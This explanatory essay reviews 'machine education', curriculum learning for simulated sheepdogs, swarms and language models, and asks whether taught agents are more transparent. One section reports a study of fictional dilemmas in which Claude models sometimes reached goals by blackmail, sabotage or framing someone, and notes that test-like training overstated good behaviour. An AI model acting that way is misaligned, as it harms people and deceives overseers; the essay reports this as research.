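Hussein, Petraki, Elsawah and Abbass described the success rates of both earlier dogs as very low. In their 2022 study, they returned to learning from rewards but divided the task differently. The dog pushes a stray towards the flock when collecting, and pushes the flock towards the goal when driving. Because both skills involve moving something from one place to another, Hussein and colleagues replaced them with a single skill, pushing, and added a second sub-task, mode selection, in which the dog chooses what to push and where.

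The pushing lessons used one sheep. The dog received 15 points for getting it to the goal and lost 0.06 for every time step. At first the sheep started very close to both the dog and the goal. Whenever the dog had succeeded in more than 80% of its last 30 attempts, the permitted starting distances grew by 0.3 units. Hussein and colleagues ran the training 15 times with this curriculum and 15 times with random starting positions. Each run lasted 10,000 attempts.

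The dogs trained with the curriculum succeeded in 91.3% of 1,500 test scenarios. The others succeeded so rarely during training that they learnt nothing useful. With random starts, an untrained dog almost never gets the sheep home by luck, so it almost never receives the 15-point reward it needs to learn from.

For mode selection, the curriculum began with 500 attempts in a small field with 15 sheep, followed by 10,000 in a field four times as wide with 50 sheep. Other dogs trained only in the large field. This time the curriculum didn't help. The dogs that had it succeeded in 94.7% of tests, while the others succeeded in 95.9% and learnt slightly faster.

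Hussein and colleagues found that dogs trained in the small field hardly ever collected the sheep, because the goal was so near that it was quicker to push each small group straight there. In the large field it was usually better to gather the sheep first, and about 60% of the choices in the first fifth of the time were to collect. Dogs that started in the small field therefore learnt a habit they later had to drop, because the task that looked easier had a different best solution. A designer can check for this by training one agent on the easy version and another on the full task, then comparing what they do.

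This study separates the effect of ordering from the effect of splitting up the job better than Gee and Abbass's does, because the dogs with and without each curriculum had the same sub-tasks. Ordering was essential for one sub-task but did not help with the other. The study did not test the value of splitting the job, since no dog learnt it as a single task. The success rate of about 96% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 32% and 50%, because the fields, flocks and learning methods all differed.

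The change from collecting and driving to pushing matters for anyone who builds a syllabus from an ontology. A person watching a sheepdog would naturally distinguish Strömbom's two behaviours, and both 2019 studies made them separate skills, but the skills were similar in form. Clayton and Abbass's two reward functions match almost line for line. Gee and Abbass's collecting network takes the positions of the dog, the stray and the flock's centre, while their driving network takes those of the dog, the flock's centre and the goal. Two such similar lessons may well be one lesson with different inputs, and a learner that treats them as one can use every attempt to improve both skills.

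The human concepts "collect" and "drive" remained as the two options in mode selection, but an ontology that contained only those two would have ruled out a lesson on pushing. The designer has to be able to revise the ontology after seeing how the learner's inputs and outputs correspond, even if that means adding a concept no farmer would have named.

Dogs that learned the switch also sometimes drove separate groups to the goal without gathering them, usually when a group was already close to the goal or the groups were far apart. Strömbom's rule does not allow this, and Gee and Abbass's hand-coded switch would have prevented it.

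### Shepherding after 2022

The group later studied who should control the curriculum. In *Learner-Centred, Teacher-Centred and Blended Curriculum Design in Swarm Systems*, Hussein, ElSawah and colleagues (2025) present case studies of all three approaches and look for ways to use an expert's knowledge without overwhelming the expert. The 2022 sheepdog's curriculum was partly learner-centred and partly teacher-centred, in the usual educational sense of those terms. The pushing lessons got harder depending on the sheepdog's own success rate, while its designers fixed the small field and the 500 attempts there in advance. Only the learner-paced part worked, though the mismatch between the two fields probably explains this better than the pacing does.

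Napolitano, Covone and colleagues in Naples (2025) arrived at a similar split in *Hierarchical Learning-Based Control for Multi-Agent Shepherding of Stochastic Autonomous Agents*, without describing it as education. They first trained one herder to drive one target, then froze that skill and trained two herders to choose among five targets. The targets don't flock together, so the herders have to deal with them one at a time. The herders succeeded in all 1,000 simulated tests. The method also worked on small wheeled robots, with all five targets inside the goal area after 62 seconds.

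A hand-written strategy also succeeded in every standard test, but more slowly. The learnt approach had a clearer advantage when conditions changed. In *Hierarchical Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Shepherding Control of Non-Cohesive Targets* (2025), Covone, Napolitano and colleagues varied how the targets moved and reacted, and found success rates above 97.5% for the learnt herders and 84.2% for a hand-written rule.

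The Naples herders learnt to drive a target without lessons ordered from easy to hard, which seems to contradict the 2022 result. The difference in rewards probably explains this. Hussein and colleagues gave their dog no reward for progress until the sheep arrived, while Napolitano and colleagues penalised the herder at every step for its distance from the target and for the target's distance from the goal. Napolitano and colleagues also used a larger goal area relative to the field. A curriculum and a more informative reward may both address the same problem, that a beginner hardly ever succeeds, so a designer who has one may not need the other.

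Splitting the task also has a drawback. Napolitano and colleagues point out that training the driving skill first and then freezing it makes learning practical, but prevents the whole system from reaching the best possible behaviour.

### Ordering data for language models

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested ordering on a much larger scale, training more than 200 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text. With the better measures of difficulty, such as variety of vocabulary, models trained in easy-to-hard order reached baseline performance in 18–45% fewer steps. Training on ordered text first and then on randomly ordered text improved final performance by up to 3.5%.

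They also ran a control that the sheepdog studies lacked. They shuffled the text used to train a model up to its best performance, then trained a new model on it. The new model beat the random baseline but did worse than the original model, which was trained on the same text in order. The benefit therefore came partly from the choice of examples and partly from their order.

The results are less favourable when an already trained model is trained further on reasoning. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tried several orders on arithmetic and logic problems, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, and found no robust advantage over random order. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), the best order put the text the model predicted least well first. The model trained in that order scored 55.8 on a mathematics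 benchmark, against 39.5 with random order and 24.3 with the most predictable text first.

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for such differences. They compared easy-to-hard order, random order and a mixture of the two. Easy-to-hard was best for Sudoku (20.5% correct, against 16.4% for random order), the mixture was best for mathematical reasoning, and random order was best for writing code. To explain this, they measured how much a training step on problems of difficulty j helps with problems of difficulty i:

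Re(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss at that difficulty rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. A value of 1 means that practice at level j helps level i as much as direct practice would, and a negative value means that it makes performance at level i worse. In Sudoku, practice on the hardest puzzles kept improving performance on the easier ones, so the model could stop training on the easy ones. In mathematics and code this transfer was much weaker, and the model needed to keep revisiting earlier material. Ding and Ye then used the measured transfer to choose the mix of difficulties during training, and beat the best fixed order by 2.6 percentage points on Sudoku, 3.8 on mathematics and 1.2 on code.

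## Whether a taught agent is more transparent and trustworthy

A curriculum that makes an agent easier to understand might be worth designing even if it leaves the agent's scores unchanged. Gee and Abbass put "transparent" in their title for this reason. They write that a neural network is a black box, so it is hard to tell which skills it is learning. They expect an agent with separately taught behaviours to have "higher explainability, modularity and maintainability".

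The argument is that a taught agent's failures are easier to diagnose. If the sheepdog leaves a stray behind and one of its networks learnt only from collecting lessons, an engineer knows to examine that network first. The syllabus lists the situations in that network's training and their order, so the engineer can check whether they included a stray that far from the flock. The network's test results show how well it collected before anyone joined it to the driving network. An engineer with a single network trained on the whole job has no such record and no obvious place to start.

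This argument supports the claim that a taught agent is more transparent, meaning that people can find out what it will do and why. Trustworthiness depends on how the agent behaves, and an artificial sheepdog could be fully transparent and still herd badly. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the agent, which can be more or less than the agent's behavior justifies.

### What a lesson's label leaves open

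A label such as "driving" describes what the designer meant to teach, but the network may have learnt a different rule that fits the same examples. In Gee and Abbass's first driving lesson, the dog starts directly behind the flock, so the dog, the flock's centre and the goal lie on one line. Walking towards the sheep, walking towards the goal and pushing the sheep to the goal all require the same move. A network trained only on this lesson could have learnt any of the three.

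The second driving lesson randomises the positions, which separates these rules, and Gee and Abbass planned three times as many games for it. But the examples came from Gee's own play, which used circling in place of stopping. A network trained on "driving" may therefore also have learnt to circle, which the label doesn't show.

Tests could reveal such things, but Gee and Abbass tested the complete agent in an open field, both during training and at the end, so the results could not show which network was responsible for a failure. If the flock's centre stayed far from the goal, for example, the collecting network could be at fault, because a scattered flock is hard to drive. Clayton and Abbass did test collecting and driving separately, as the argument for transparency requires.

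The 2020 paper's ontology conditions leave the same gap, since they don't test what a lesson actually teaches. Neither that paper nor the two 2019 studies measured whether an agent's curriculum helped people understand it better or trust it more appropriately.

Such an experiment could give two groups of farmers the same sheepdog. One group would also receive the dog's syllabus and its test results for each module, while the other would receive only its overall success rate. Each farmer would predict whether the dog will succeed in each of several new fields, then decide whether to use it there. If the curriculum helps, the first group should predict more accurately and rely on the dog mainly where it succeeds.

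The literature on explanation supports such a test. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews sixty years of work on human-machine collaboration and treats explanation as a way to give people and machines a shared picture of their work, including how the system works and where its limits are. An engineer might learn some of this from a list of the agent's lessons, but a farmer might learn very little.

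### Narrow modules are easier to check

A good reply to the worry about labels is that nobody has to know the rule inside a module if the module is narrow enough to test thoroughly. Four numbers describe the positions of a stray and of the flock's centre relative to the dog. If each number can take ten values, there are 10,000 situations, which a simulator could run through quickly. The whole task also requires the position of the goal, which raises the total to a million, and varying the size of the flock would raise it further.

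The best evidence for this reply comes from the swarm that had to decide whether a grid contained more black or white cells. Wise and colleagues tested each skill separately with 25 agents on a small 38-by-38 grid, and compared most of the learnt skills with hand-written alternatives.

| Skill | Measure | Learnt | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating among other agents | Different cells visited per minute | 41.9 | 41.1 |
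| Choosing between sensing and broadcasting | Accuracy of the choice | 83% | 76% |
| Deciding when to commit | Agents that committed to the right answer | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Deciding when to commit | Average time to commit | 0.31 minutes | 1.89 minutes |

The agents that had taken the lesson on when to commit committed almost at once and were right half the time, no better than chance. The reward doesn't explain this. An agent gained 100 points for committing to the right answer, lost 400 for the wrong one, and lost 0.025 for each step it waited. At 50% accuracy, an agent loses about 150 points on average. The hand-written rule, which waits until an agent's running estimate is close to black or white, would have earned nearly 90. Whatever the cause, the module had not learnt the skill, even though its reward was sensible and its label was accurate.

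The separate test revealed the problem before the module went into the finished swarm, so Wise and colleagues used the hand-written rule instead. They also replaced the learnt navigation with a simple rule that worked equally well with less computing. Under that rule, an agent goes forward if it can, turns at random if blocked, and turns inwards at a corner. They wrote it after watching the trained agents, so the lesson helped people find a rule that anyone can read. That seems to me a better kind of transparency than a labelled network offers, although it depends on the skill being simple.

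However, a separate test of a skill is useful only if it measures the right thing. For the skill of weighting other agents' opinions, Wise and colleagues measured how close the weights were to ideal ones and how close an agent's running estimate was to the correct answer. The method with the worst weights produced the best estimates, so a designer who checked only the weights would have rejected it.

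Wise and colleagues warn that perfecting each module's skill may not produce the best overall strategy, and suggest judging every skill by the swarm's final accuracy and speed. This would align the lessons with the task but make it harder to tell which module caused a success or failure.

### A swarm with malicious members

The same study is the group's nearest approach to a lesson about trust, because the agents had to decide how much weight to give messages that might be false. During the lesson, 5% of the agents were malicious. An agent's estimate runs from 0 (certainly black) to 1 (certainly white), and each message moves it:

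new estimate = (1 − weight) × old estimate + weight × message

With a constant weight of 0.1, a false "black" message moves an estimate of 0.9 down to 0.81. Wise and colleagues compared constant weights with a formula that gives less weight to messages that conflict with the current estimate:

weight = λ × (1 − |message − estimate|)

Here λ is the maximum weight. If λ is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, a "white" message has a weight of 0.9 and a "black" one a weight of 0.1. This protects an agent that is already right, but an agent that has settled on the wrong answer also discounts correct messages.

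The final tests used 100 agents on a grid of 150 by 150 cells. The agents used either the formula or constant weights in place of the learnt weighting, so their only learnt skill was choosing between sensing and broadcasting. As the malicious share rose from zero to 90%, accuracy fell by 13.1 percentage points with constant weights and by 14.7 with the formula, and decisions took about half a minute longer with both methods. The differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, with average p-values of 0.56 for accuracy and 0.71 for time.

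It is suspicious that the swarm lost so little accuracy when nine in ten agents were lying. If the malicious agents had mixed evenly with the rest and everyone had broadcast equally often, about 90% of messages would have been false, and averaging them would have led most agents to the wrong answer. Wise and colleagues point out that the malicious agents started next to one another, that agents could reach only their immediate neighbours, and that the swarm decided before the two groups had mixed much. The test therefore provides little evidence about resistance to malicious agents spread throughout a swarm.

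Without malicious agents, the swarm was right 99.7% of the time and took 5.1 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for the group's earlier swarm. But the earlier figures came from a different simulation, and hand-written rules handled most of the task in the new one.

### Ethics in the curriculum

In *A model of symbiomemesis*, Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2021) want machine education to include the knowledge an AI system needs to fit into society, such as ethics, moral values and trust. They coined "symbiomemesis" for a trustworthy, effective steady state of mental interaction between humans and autonomous systems, to distinguish it from symbiosis between species. It relies on machine education and two-way communication between people and AI systems. The paper combines the two in a formal computational model intended to support teams of humans and machines.

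The idea goes back to the group's 2015 work on trusted autonomy, in which Abbass and colleagues proposed "Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis", a decision-making network whose nodes are people or computers. The 2021 version adds an education for the machine. A formal model can define the relationship that should result, but it would take experiments with people to show that the education produces it.

In UNSW's announcement of the 2021 paper, Abbass says machine education may be "our only practically sound hope". The announcement promises systems that can pass assessments and qualify to work alongside experts, but it doesn't describe an ethics lesson or a pass mark. The sheepdog and swarm experiments don't include an ethics lesson either. Their closest equivalents are a penalty for disturbing sheep and a lesson on weighting opinions, which ended up as a formula. Abbass's remark is far too strong for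 this evidence.

Part of the difficulty is measurement. Clayton and Abbass split skills until each can be measured by a formula. This works for getting closer to a stray, but it is much harder to see what formula would measure honesty or fairness. A designer could instead test behaviour in particular situations, but would then have to show that good behaviour there carries over to other situations.

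Some researchers would object to the goal of making a machine a colleague. Tong traces this idea to J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 essay on "man-computer symbiosis", and contrasts it with Ben Shneiderman's view that people should build powerful tools. Shneiderman argues that talk of machine teammates obscures who is responsible, and offers as models devices such as digital cameras, which automate much but leave the user in control. This objection applies more to symbiomemesis than to curricula, since a designer can also teach a tool by lessons. Tong also reports that teams of humans and AI tend to do worse than the AI alone at judgements and decisions, but better at creating content. A final exam for the machine alone would therefore not measure how well it performs with people.

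### Teaching values to large language models

Studies of large language models now provide better evidence on whether ethics lessons carry over. The most relevant come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, though its researchers do not present this work as machine education. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

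The obvious lesson, training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaves well, reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also discussed its ethics and values, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried a quite different lesson, in which the model advises a user who faces the dilemma. This matched the best result with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of about 85 million, and the model did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered greatly. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

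Lessons that gave reasons worked much better than lessons that only showed the right action, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to put ethics in a curriculum. But a sheepdog network with ten hidden nodes cannot learn from a written argument the way a language model can.

The results also show that tests resembling the lessons can overstate how well a model behaves. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In the Canberra scheme's terms, a summative assessment needs situations unlike any in the syllabus, because otherwise a student who has only learnt the exam may pass.

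What a student learns from a lesson also depends on what it learnt earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. This supports the group's belief that order matters, but it also means that a lesson and its label alone cannot explain what a student learnt. The designer of a small sheepdog network can record everything it was trained on, but nobody has read all the text used to train a large language model.

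Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, once aimed mainly to break networks down into components that people could fully understand. It now gives more attention to monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A good syllabus could help trace those causes by showing what a model had practised, but it couldn't show what the model was computing when it acted.

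### Reception

The University of Canberra's page for *A model of symbiomemesis* lists 24 citations, a modest number for a 2021 paper that its authors present as part of a revolution in AI. A citation count doesn't show whether anyone else has used the method. Some of the press coverage added little to UNSW's announcement. *Classrooms could train AI*, on an Australian education careers site, repeats whole passages of the announcement, though it changes the claim that educated systems "will" fit into workplaces more successfully to "may".

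The term "machine education" also has no single settled meaning. *Hyperspectral imaging for chemicals identification* defines it as building a machine that uses physical models and information that stay the same from one problem to another. The machine uses a model of how materials reflect light to compute its own training set from unlabelled data. This involves little that resembles lessons or assessments, so a search for the term will return work unrelated to Abbass's.

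There is no known published criticism of machine education by name. That probably reflects a lack of attention more than agreement, since few people outside the group seem to have taken up the method.
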